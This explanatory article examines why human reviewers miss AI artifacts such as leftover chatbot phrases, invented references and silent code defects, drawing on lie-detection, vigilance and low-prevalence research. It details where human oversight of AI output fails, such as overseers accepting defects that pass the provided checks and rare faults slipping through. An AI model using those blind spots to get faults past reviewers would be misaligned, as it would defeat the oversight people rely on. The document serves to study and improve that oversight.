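# Why human overseers miss obvious AI artifacts, and what that means for oversight

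## What counts as an obvious artifact and how misses are measured

In 2024 the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published an article on lithium-metal batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". This is a chatbot's reply, which the authors had apparently pasted in along with the text they had asked for. The journal later retracted the article.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce text and code in many lines of work, and people are supposed to check this output before anyone relies on it. Editors and peer reviewers check manuscripts, doctors check suggested diagnoses, programmers check code, and raters check the answers that developers use to train the next model. This checking, called human oversight, works only if the checker notices what is wrong, and people often miss faults that seem obvious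 once someone points them out.

An artifact here is a visible trace or fault that an AI leaves in its output. A reviewer is anyone whose task includes checking an output before it is used.

### Kinds of artifact

Leftover chatbot phrases are the most obvious artifacts. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) collected 500 journal articles and conference papers that seemed to contain undeclared AI text, including the battery article. In 55% of them, "I" appeared where it could only mean the chatbot. Almost half mentioned a last knowledge update (the date at which a model's training data end) or something similar. Nearly a third had the "Certainly, here is" opening, and 12% contained "Regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT that authors had copied along with the answer. Glynn found most of these papers by searching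 Google Scholar for such phrases, so the percentages partly reflect the search terms.

Invented references vary much more in how easily a reader can spot them. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 false references by their most conspicuous fault. The AI-detection company GPTZero had found these references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

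| Kind of false reference | Number | What is wrong | Difficulty of detection, as Ansari rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Authors, title and journal are all invented, as in an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | Easy |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Real and false details mix, such as a real group of co-authors with a title they never used | Hard |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | The link works but leads to a different paper | Very hard |
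| Placeholder | 2 | Nobody filled in the template, so the author is "Firstname Lastname" | Trivial |
| Plausible title | 1 | The title suits the field and the named author, but no such work exists | Medium |

Every one of the hundred had a second fault. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 had a title that suited the field, which may be all a hurried reader checks. Ansari did the sorting alone, and the line between total fabrication and partial corruption is blurry. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, uses a similar split between "chimeric" references and "likely fabricated" ones, including one that lists its author as "The AI Guy".

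A reader can spot a self-contradiction without checking an outside source. If a summary gives the number of patients in a medical trial as 40 in its second paragraph and 60 in its fifth, the reader only has to remember both numbers, though they may be pages apart.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) calls a defect silent when the code breaks a requirement but passes the checks provided, and blatant when the checks fail. In one of the paper's tasks, an AI coding agent wrote a function to total a member's charges, and the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error, but anyone who tried that case or read the code with refunds in mind would have seen it.

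That leaves the general style of machine text, with its frequent caveats, conversational tone and customer-service helpfulness. This style suggests how someone produced the text, but it isn't a fault in itself, and a paragraph written this way may be entirely accurate.

### Obvious once you know

When people call an artifact obvious, they usually mean that it is easy to see once someone has pointed it out. Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a reader would have noticed it unprompted. Someone who searches for "as an AI language model" already knows what the fault looks like, unlike a peer reviewer reading for the argument. Ansari's difficulty ratings have the same weakness, because Ansari knew that all hundred references were false when rating them.

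The better test of whether an artifact is obvious is how many reviewers catch it when nobody has told them it is there. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects in their experiment themselves, but the results still surprised them. Participants fixed the refund defect in 75% of attempts and a defect in another task in only 8%, a gap that had not appeared in the pilot. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom had realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without properly checking it. One said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". These are recollections from a few people, and they concern the lapse in checking more than the visibility of any particular fault, but they are consistent with the experiment.

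### Who wrote it, and whether it is wrong

People often confuse judging whether a machine wrote a text with judging whether the text is wrong, but these are separate tasks. A phrase left over from a chatbot's reply is evidence about who wrote the text, whereas an invented reference is an error no matter who wrote it.

Two of Glynn's cases involve the same stray button label, "regenerate response". In one, the label appeared in an article's reference list. The journal *PLOS ONE* re-examined the whole bibliography and found that 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. In the other, the authors explained in a correction in the journal *Toxins* that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some added text and had left the label in through haste. The label was a good reason to check both articles more closely, but readers could not tell from it which of them had false content.

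The trace is also much easier to remove than the error. Glynn points out that light proofreading would remove the tell-tale phrases and leave the invented content in place. With slightly more careful copying, the 18 references in the *PLOS ONE* article might never have come to light.

Knowing that an AI wrote something also doesn't ensure that people will catch its defects. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that an AI agent had written the code, because they had asked it to, but in 43 of 71 attempts they still left the silent defect in. Even a false reference is weak evidence about who wrote a paper. Ansari traced one of the hundred to the reference list of an earlier preprint, which its authors later corrected, and suggests that a language model learned the error in training. A person who copied the entry by hand would have produced the same false reference.

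### Four steps at which a check can fail

A miss can happen in four ways. The reviewer may not look where the artifact is, may look but not notice it, may notice it but explain it away, or may recognise it as an artifact but do nothing.

The "Firstname Lastname" reference, which also carried a note that its link was still to come, could have got past a reviewer in four ways, and the published paper would look the same in each case. The reviewer might never have reached the bibliography, or might have skimmed it and noticed only that it was long and neatly formatted. The reviewer might also have seen the entry and assumed the authors would complete it before printing, or known what it meant but left it to the copy editor.

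The steps are meant to organize cases, not to explain how attention works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight along similar lines. The overseer needs to have the relevant information, detect the cue in it and interpret the cue correctly, and then needs the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene. Their list begins a little earlier, with whether the information reaches the overseer. That matters for silent defects, because a reviewer can study passed checks closely and still learn nothing about the fault.

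Most records of missed artifacts show only the outcome. Dissanayake and colleagues logged what their participants did, so their 43 misses can be laid against the steps:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory check and made none of their own.
- In 28, the participant did check further, but in 23 of these the checks were generic and in 5 they went after the wrong risk.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence that exposed the fault and did not see what it meant.
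- In 4, the participant recognised the fault and did not manage to repair it.

The fit is loose towards the end, because we can't tell from a log whether the five explained an odd result away or never took it in, and the four may well have tried. Still, about two thirds of the misses came from people who were looking at the wrong thing.

### Catch rate, false alarms and sensitivity

A count of misses is not enough to judge a reviewer, because anyone can avoid misses by flagging everything. Signal detection theory therefore uses two rates. The catch rate, which textbooks call the hit rate, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags.

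Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model behind the two counts. Each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some faulty items look clean and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion, and that level is the criterion. A lower criterion catches more faults and raises more false alarms, while a higher one does the opposite. To do better on both counts at once, the reviewer has to be better at telling the groups apart. That ability is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

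d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the normal, bell-shaped curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The measure of the criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. A positive c indicates reluctance to flag.

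Separating sensitivity from response bias changes what one concludes. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the wording of the reasonable-doubt instructions changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who monitor AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

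Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. The share of outputs that are faulty, here 1%, is called the prevalence. The reviewer catches 60% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| Total | about 26 | about 974 | 1,000 |

The reviewer misses four faults. Only 6 of the roughly 26 flags are right, so whoever follows them up will mostly find nothing wrong. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, d′ is about 2.3 and c is about 0.9. This reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones fairly well but is reluctant to flag them.

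Overall accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is 97.6%. A colleague who passes everything unread would score 99%, because nearly all the items are sound and accuracy mostly depends on passing those. By the usual convention, the colleague's d′ is 0.

Accuracy also depends on how many outputs are faulty, even if the reviewer's performance stays the same. If half of the 1,000 outputs were faulty and both rates were unchanged, accuracy would fall to 79%, while the share of correct flags would rise to 97%. (In practice the rates would change too, since people flag less readily when faults are rare.) An experiment in which half the items are faulty can therefore make flags seem much more reliable than they are in ordinary work.

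The same reviewer could catch more faults by flagging items more readily. If d′ stays at 2.3 and c falls to 0, the catch rate rises to 88%, or about nine in ten, but the number of sound items flagged rises from 20 to about 123 and accuracy drops by ten points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed fault and who has to deal with the false alarms. Catching nine in ten without extra false alarms would take a d′ of about 3.3, which the reviewer can't reach just by being told to be more suspicious.

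d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, which cannot be tested with simple flag-or-pass data. Small samples are a more practical worry. Catching six out of ten faults is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Outside the laboratory, the total number of faults is usually unknown. GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and found false references in 53, or about 1%. This doesn't give the reviewers' catch rate, because nobody counted the false references that reviewers spotted before acceptance. Glynn's 500 papers are also all misses. To measure a catch rate, somebody has to know in advance where the faults are, most reliably by planting them.

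## Lie-detection experiments and the habit of assuming honesty

Psychologists who study lie detection know which statements are false because they asked participants to lie. Since the 1940s they have run hundreds of experiments in which some people lie or tell the truth and others try to tell the difference, so detection rates have been measured many times. A lie told by a person differs from an artifact left by a machine, but both get past people who assume that what they are given is sound, and lie-detection researchers have thought hard about why people assume it.

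### Half truths, half lies

In the standard experiment, volunteers make short statements, often on video, on topics such as their opinions or something they have seen. Some of them lie. Other volunteers, usually students, then judge whether each statement is a lie. Usually half of the statements are lies, so a judge who guesses will get about 50% right.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished reports of such experiments, with a total of 24,483 judges. They left out any study in which the judges had special training, used a polygraph or already knew the speakers. In a typical study, about 40 judges each saw 16 statements, each a little under a minute long.

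On average, the judges classified 54% of the statements correctly, and no group averaged more than 73%. They were right about 61.3% of the truths but only 47.6% of the lies, because they tended to believe the statements, calling about 57% of them true.

A catch rate of 47.6% and a false alarm rate of 38.7% give a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 2.3 for the previous section's imaginary reviewer of 1,000 outputs. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over many different studies. Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing such a small ability, because most effects studied in social psychology are even smaller. They also found that in studies where judges caught more of the lies, the judges also wrongly doubted more of the truths. The studies differed mostly in the judges' criterion and much less in their sensitivity.

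### Belief as the starting point

All these judges knew that some of the statements might be lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, thinks that outside the laboratory people seldom consider whether someone is lying. According to Levine's truth-default theory, set out in a 2014 article and later in a book, they assume by default that others are honest.

Listeners start by assuming that a message is honest, without considering that it might be a lie. This is called the truth default. David Clare and Levine tried to observe it by having people list their thoughts after hearing true and false statements, some of them implausible. Among participants whom the researchers had not yet asked about honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned it.

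A listener starts to doubt only after what Levine calls a trigger. The speaker may have an obvious motive to lie, or may look and sound shifty. The story may contradict itself or clash with something the listener knows. Or someone else may warn the listener.

If the trigger is strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious and looks for evidence. It takes more evidence to conclude that the speaker lied than it took to become suspicious. A listener who doesn't find enough may stay suspicious for a while, but eventually goes back to believing the speaker. Many lies come out only much later, when the liar confesses or other evidence turns up.

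Levine originally attributed the tendency to believe others to flawed or lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor ability to catch lies, but he later decided that it serves them well. Most people tell the truth most of the time. When Serota, Levine and Boster surveyed 1,000 Americans, the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero, and a few people told most of the lies. Checking also takes time and effort. In *When to believe lies*, an essay on the IAI website, Levine imagines a world in which people had to assess the truth of all the information they received, and uncertainty would slow them down.

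### When most messages are honest

Hee Sun Park and Levine put part of this argument into a formula in 2001:

accuracy = (share of honest messages × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Since people judge truths better than lies, their accuracy rises with the share of honest messages. Using Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61.3% for truths and 47.6% for lies, accuracy would be about 54% when half the messages are honest and about 61% when 95% are. A person who never leaves the truth default gets every truth right and every lie wrong, so their accuracy equals the share of honest messages.

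| | Accuracy when 50% of messages are honest | Accuracy when 95% are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Average laboratory judge | 54% | 61% |
| Person who believes everything | 50% | 95% |

When lies are rare, believing every message is far more accurate than relying on the laboratory judges, but it catches no lies, just as passing every AI output unread catches no problems. If 50 of 1,000 messages were lies, the judges would catch about 24 of them and wrongly doubt about 367 honest messages, or roughly 15 false accusations for every lie caught.

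The truth default can be a bad rule for checking work even if it suits conversation. Among friends, doubting 15 honest statements to catch one lie would be a terrible trade-off. But a reviewer who doubts a sound reference only has to look it up, and may be happy to check 15 good ones to find one that doesn't exist.

Levine and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in several experiments, and accuracy rose with that share, in line with the formula. The calculations above assume that judges would catch the same share of lies when 5% of messages are lies as when 50% are, which they probably would not.

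### Weak cues and unused ones

People do badly even when they are trying to catch lies, and the truth default doesn't explain why. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared two explanations. One is that people rely on the wrong signs. In a survey covering 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51 of them, but it is no guide to whether someone is lying. The other is that liars give away so little that even a judge who looked for the right signs would struggle.

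To separate these, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge from uncertain evidence. For each cue, they compared its correlation with actual lying to its correlation with judges' verdicts of lying. The amount of detail in a story, for example, correlates −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with verdicts of lying. Liars give slightly less detail, so judges are right to treat a lack of detail as a sign of lying.

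Across many such cues, the ones judges relied on overlapped a great deal with the ones that give liars away. Eye contact correlated only −0.15 with judges' verdicts, though people may say that they watch the eyes. Verdicts correlated much more strongly with whether the speaker seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that lie-catchers fail mainly because the cues are weak. Teaching people what to look for should therefore help less than making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

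Levine also has little faith in watching how people behave, and recommends comparing what they say with outside evidence or asking questions that draw out facts. In one study, experts who could question suspected cheaters freely judged more than 90% of them correctly.

The weak-cue explanation fits some AI artifacts better than others. A fluent chatbot paragraph, like a competent lie, offers only weak cues, and people struggle to tell such text from human writing even when they try. But the chatbot's reply at the start of the battery article is about as strong as a cue can be. If an editor and the referees all let it through, weak cues can't explain why.

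People who are trying to judge honesty generally use a strong cue when they have one. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, cites an experiment in which judges knew the motive behind each statement, which settled whether it was true, and they were almost always right. But in other work Street describes, Blair, Levine and Shaw gave judges background facts about a crime, such as where it happened and what the thief took. These facts made lies easier to detect only if the researchers encouraged the judges to attend to them. Similarly, a peer reviewer has the bibliography and every means of checking it, but is paying attention to the argument.

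In Levine's theory, a leftover chatbot phrase should act as a trigger for suspicion because it makes no sense in context, but it can do so only if the reader takes it in. The theory concerns how people judge a message they have understood, so it offers little help with a line they skimmed over.

It is also unclear whether the theory applies to AI artifacts. Levine defines deception by its purpose, and a language model may have no purpose when it invents a reference. The author who pasted in the reference may sincerely believe that the work exists. Extending the theory from lies to artifacts still seems reasonable, because a reviewer who accepts the reference is trusting that somebody looked it up, but the lie-detection experiments did not test this extension.

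### Street's objections and Levine's replies

Street's main criticism of truth-default theory is that it describes more than it predicts. Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so whenever somebody disbelieves a message, a defender of the theory can call some earlier event the trigger. The same problem arises with missed artifacts. Without an independent measure of a trigger's strength, a defender can explain why a referee noticed a stray button label by calling it a strong enough trigger, or why the referee missed it by calling it too weak.

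Street also doubts that belief is a default. In Street's account, ALIED ("adaptive lie detector"), people use evidence about the particular statement, and when that evidence is weak they rely on what they know about the situation. Most people are usually honest, so honesty is usually the sensible guess. Where people expect lies, they guess the opposite, as police officers tend to do. Street cites experiments in which people leaned towards disbelief as quickly and easily as towards belief, which would be surprising if belief were automatic and doubt took extra work.

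Levine, by contrast, reports never having collected data that leaned towards disbelief, even in a 1990 experiment that deliberately made people suspicious. Levine also distinguishes the default assumption of honesty from the bias that experimenters measure, because anyone asked "truth or lie?" is already thinking about lies. On this view, how fast they answer reveals little about people who haven't been asked.

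Researchers also disagree about how suspicion affects accuracy. Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that distrustful people did worse than chance, and attributed this to reliance on false cues. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, replied that such cues are generally useless rather than misleading, so relying on them should lower accuracy to chance but no further. In Levine's view, suspicion helps people catch lies but also makes them doubt more truths, and the two effects average out. Stel and colleagues answered that their findings extend the earlier work without contradicting it. The effects average out only if people judge equal numbers of lies and truths. If 95% of the statements were honest, the extra doubts about truths would far outnumber the extra lies caught.

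### AI-written messages that nobody suspects

If people judge honesty by making an informed guess, as Street argues, those who know that AI-written messages are common should be at least a little suspicious of a polished email. Levine's truth-default theory predicts that they won't be suspicious until something raises the question. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) bears on this dispute, though it was not designed to settle it.

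In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, 647 American adults imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, with light editing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The instructions did not mention AI. Zhu and Molnar randomly varied what participants learned about the email before they gave their ratings.

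| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot might have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores combine the ten ratings on a standardized scale, where 0 is about the average for all participants. People who learned nothing about the email's origin rated Alex about as well as people who believed that Alex had written it, and the difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. They probably did care about AI use, since people who knew that a chatbot had written the email rated Alex harshly. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a similar penalty, both for messages that people wrote with AI's help and for messages that AI wrote entirely.

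Merely raising the possibility of AI made a modest difference. Zhu and Molnar treat an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average of the two impressions that the reader would have if the facts were known:

impression when uncertain = (1 − p) × impression of a human writer + p × impression of an AI user

Substituting the scores and solving for p, the probability that the reader assigns to AI, gives p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or 19.4% with unrounded scores. For people who learned nothing, the same calculation gives a value slightly below zero. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the past two weeks.

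The 19% may not be what participants really believed. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that people may give Alex the benefit of the doubt, while privately putting the chance much higher, if they think wrongly accusing a friend is worse than being fooled. Participants may also prefer not to think of their friends as people who send machine-written thanks. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but that only 34% of the people close to them had.

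Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 new participants, and they published the two together in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the new material included a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent. Those who knew nothing about the text's origin credited the sender with as much mental effort as those who believed a person had written it did.

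In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that when people knew nothing about a message's origin, those who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than those who never used it. The frequent users were slightly more forgiving than others when they knew that a chatbot had written the message.

This is a problem for Street's account. In the first experiment, people who used chatbots more also tended to think that more of their fellow Americans used them. An informed guess should draw on that kind of background knowledge, but it seems to have had no effect on how they saw Alex. Street could reply that ALIED is about how people judge whether a statement is honest, and that nobody had asked these readers to judge that.

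Nobody had asked the readers to check anything either, and they had nothing at stake, so they were not reviewers in the sense used here. Zhu and Molnar also varied what readers knew about a message but kept its wording the same. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a stray "Regenerate response" at the end of the email would have made people suspicious.

Molnar told Dolan that university teachers behave quite differently. Most of them now look for AI as part of their job, and some have become so vigilant that they see it in writing that may be entirely human. Zhu and Molnar are testing what produces this suspicion. It might be high stakes, as in grading and hiring, or people might need to have a bad experience themselves.

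## Watching for rare signals on radar, lung scans and airport screens

Radar operators, radiologists and airport screeners know they are supposed to find something, so the truth default can't explain what they miss. But their targets rarely appear, and they may have to look for hours. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War and have found that people miss more when the watch is long and when the target is rare.

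### Mackworth's clock

Radar operators in wartime Britain tended to miss faint signals towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a laboratory version of their job and published his results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, about one per second. It made a double jump twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, and the person watching had to report each one. The test lasted two hours, and fewer than 1% of the pointer's movements were double jumps.

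The catch rate fell by 10% to 15% during the first half hour, then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and it happens mostly with weak signals. An operator at the end of a watch might overlook a small, dim echo but would probably notice a large flashing one. An AI artifact as blatant as a stray "Regenerate response" may still be a weak signal, because it appears in the same type as the text around it.

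In most of these experiments, false alarms fall along with catches, so the criterion rises while sensitivity (d′) barely changes. Sensitivity falls in some tasks, mainly when events come quickly (about 24 or more a minute) and people have to compare each one with something they remember. A reader who checks whether a trial had 40 patients or 60 also relies on memory, but can set the pace.

### Exhaustion or boredom

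Researchers disagree about why detection declines. According to one theory, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. People find vigilance tasks stressful, and their stress hormone levels rise. Brain scans show that activity in the prefrontal cortex declines as detection does. Detection also declines more steeply in fast tasks that put a heavier load on memory.

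The rival theory is that the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on. In the 1960s, Jane Mackworth found that adding artificial signals resembling the real ones reduced the decline. If exhaustion were the cause, having more to respond to should have made the decline worse. She also gave half of her 56 participants a strong amphetamine and the other half a placebo. The drug did not improve sensitivity, but it greatly reduced the decline.

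Much of this evidence fits either theory. A stimulant might supply extra resources as well as relieve boredom, and forcing oneself to pay attention to something dull may itself be stressful. In 2015 Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise, in which total resources stay the same but people gradually lose control over them, so more go to daydreaming. The dispute matters for anyone who organizes checking, because an exhausted reviewer needs less to do, while a bored one might do better with more faults to find.

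### Rare targets

Even a fresh observer misses a larger share of targets when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

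Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reported a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them did the task in the usual way:

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

All three rows give a d′ of about 3.7, so people could tell tools from other objects equally well throughout, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a tool.

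*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern after pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

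Some of these misses happen because people press "no" out of habit and see the tool just afterwards. Fleck and Mitroff gave their other ten participants a key for reversing their previous answer, and those participants missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. In 2009, however, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that a correction key did not remove the effect when people searched more complex images of luggage.

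Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray instead of less than three seconds. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists had found no significant effect. But slower reading evidently doesn't guarantee protection. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported on a study in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read the cases in a single sitting with many cancers, and 30% when the researchers scattered the cases through ordinary clinic work.

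The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer might therefore see false references fairly often and still be unprepared for a placeholder like "Firstname Lastname", since only two of Ansari's hundred false references were placeholders.

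### Why a careful reviewer should demand more evidence

Becoming more reluctant to flag when faults are rare isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given level of suspicion is among faulty items than among sound ones. If p is the prevalence of faults, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the item is faulty:

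odds of a fault = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio

Flagging is worthwhile when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the ideal threshold:

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of the items are faulty, the threshold is 1, so the reviewer should flag anything that looks more like a faulty item than a sound one. At p = 0.01, there are 99 sound items for every faulty one, so the threshold rises to 99. The reviewer should then flag an item only if its appearance is more than 99 times as likely in a faulty item as in a sound one.

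In the normal-curve model, the criterion c equals the natural logarithm of this threshold divided by d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.3, like the imaginary one who checked 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Faults missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 80% | 0.1% |
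| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1 | 13% | 13% |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm and there are 10 faults among 1,000 outputs, this reviewer does best by missing eight of the faults and raising about one false alarm. Catching more faults would add more false alarms than it prevented misses. The reviewer in the original example missed only four, which would be ideal if a miss were about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

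A high miss rate can therefore be a sensible response to rarity, but only if misses do little harm. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than recalling a healthy patient, and a reviewer can check a suspicious reference in a minute or two. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed too many tools even by a standard that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. With a d′ of 3.7 and a prevalence of 2%, they should have missed about 21%, but they missed 31%, even though the researchers had told them it was imperative not to miss any.

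### The gorilla in the lung scan

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists looking for signs of cancer would notice something they didn't expect. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small lumps that may be cancerous. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last set, where it faded in and out over five images.

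Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing the gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked directly at it. These 12 looked in the right place but did not notice what was there, which is a failure at the second of the four steps described earlier. Anyone relying on a log of where reviewers looked, or which pages they opened, would wrongly conclude that these 12 had checked.

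Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from missing a rare target that people know might appear. The paper also notes that people see an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are looking for. In one experiment, people who followed black shapes and ignored white ones noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one. In the lung scans, the nodules people were looking for were bright, and the gorilla was dark.

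Expertise can make people more or less likely to miss something unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They interpret this as a sign of skill, since experts have learned to filter out what doesn't matter. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees missed a gun in plain view on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The gun was relevant to police work, but the gorilla was irrelevant to matching fingerprints. An experienced peer reviewer might likewise notice a flawed method quickly but be slow to notice a chatbot's greeting.

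### From images to text

The closest written counterpart of the gorilla experiment used radiology reports. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four reports to read, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. Depending on the physician, the sentence was either a line from the television series *Doctor Who* ("Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead") or a normal finding from an eye examination, inserted in a report on a body scan.

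Of the physicians who got the *Doctor Who* line, 75% noted it, compared with 22% of those who got the eye examination. Training made no significant difference. Only one participant spoke of contacting the radiology department about the odd sentence, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. A leftover chatbot phrase is more like the *Doctor Who* line, while an invented reference in the right format is more like the eye examination.

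The true rates of noticing may be higher, because Kates and colleagues did not ask each physician directly about the sentence, and some may have seen it and said nothing. The experiment also does not meet the strict definition that Hults and colleagues set out, because a physician looking for abnormalities in a report has some reason to watch for a nonsensical sentence. This makes the experiment more relevant to checking AI output, since reviewers usually have a general instruction to look for problems too.

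Experiments with emails come closest to testing the low-prevalence effect in text. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) gave participants a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell at an increasing rate as attacks became rarer. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) reports a sample of 33 students. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% result would rest on about 33 attacks, three for each of 11 people.

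Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which better automatic filters let fewer attacks reach people, who then become more likely to miss the ones that do. The same could happen to reviewers as AI models make fewer errors. Better filters can still be worth having, because the total number of misses can fall. At Wolfe's miss rates, people checking 1,000 items would miss 35 targets at 50% prevalence and three at 1%.

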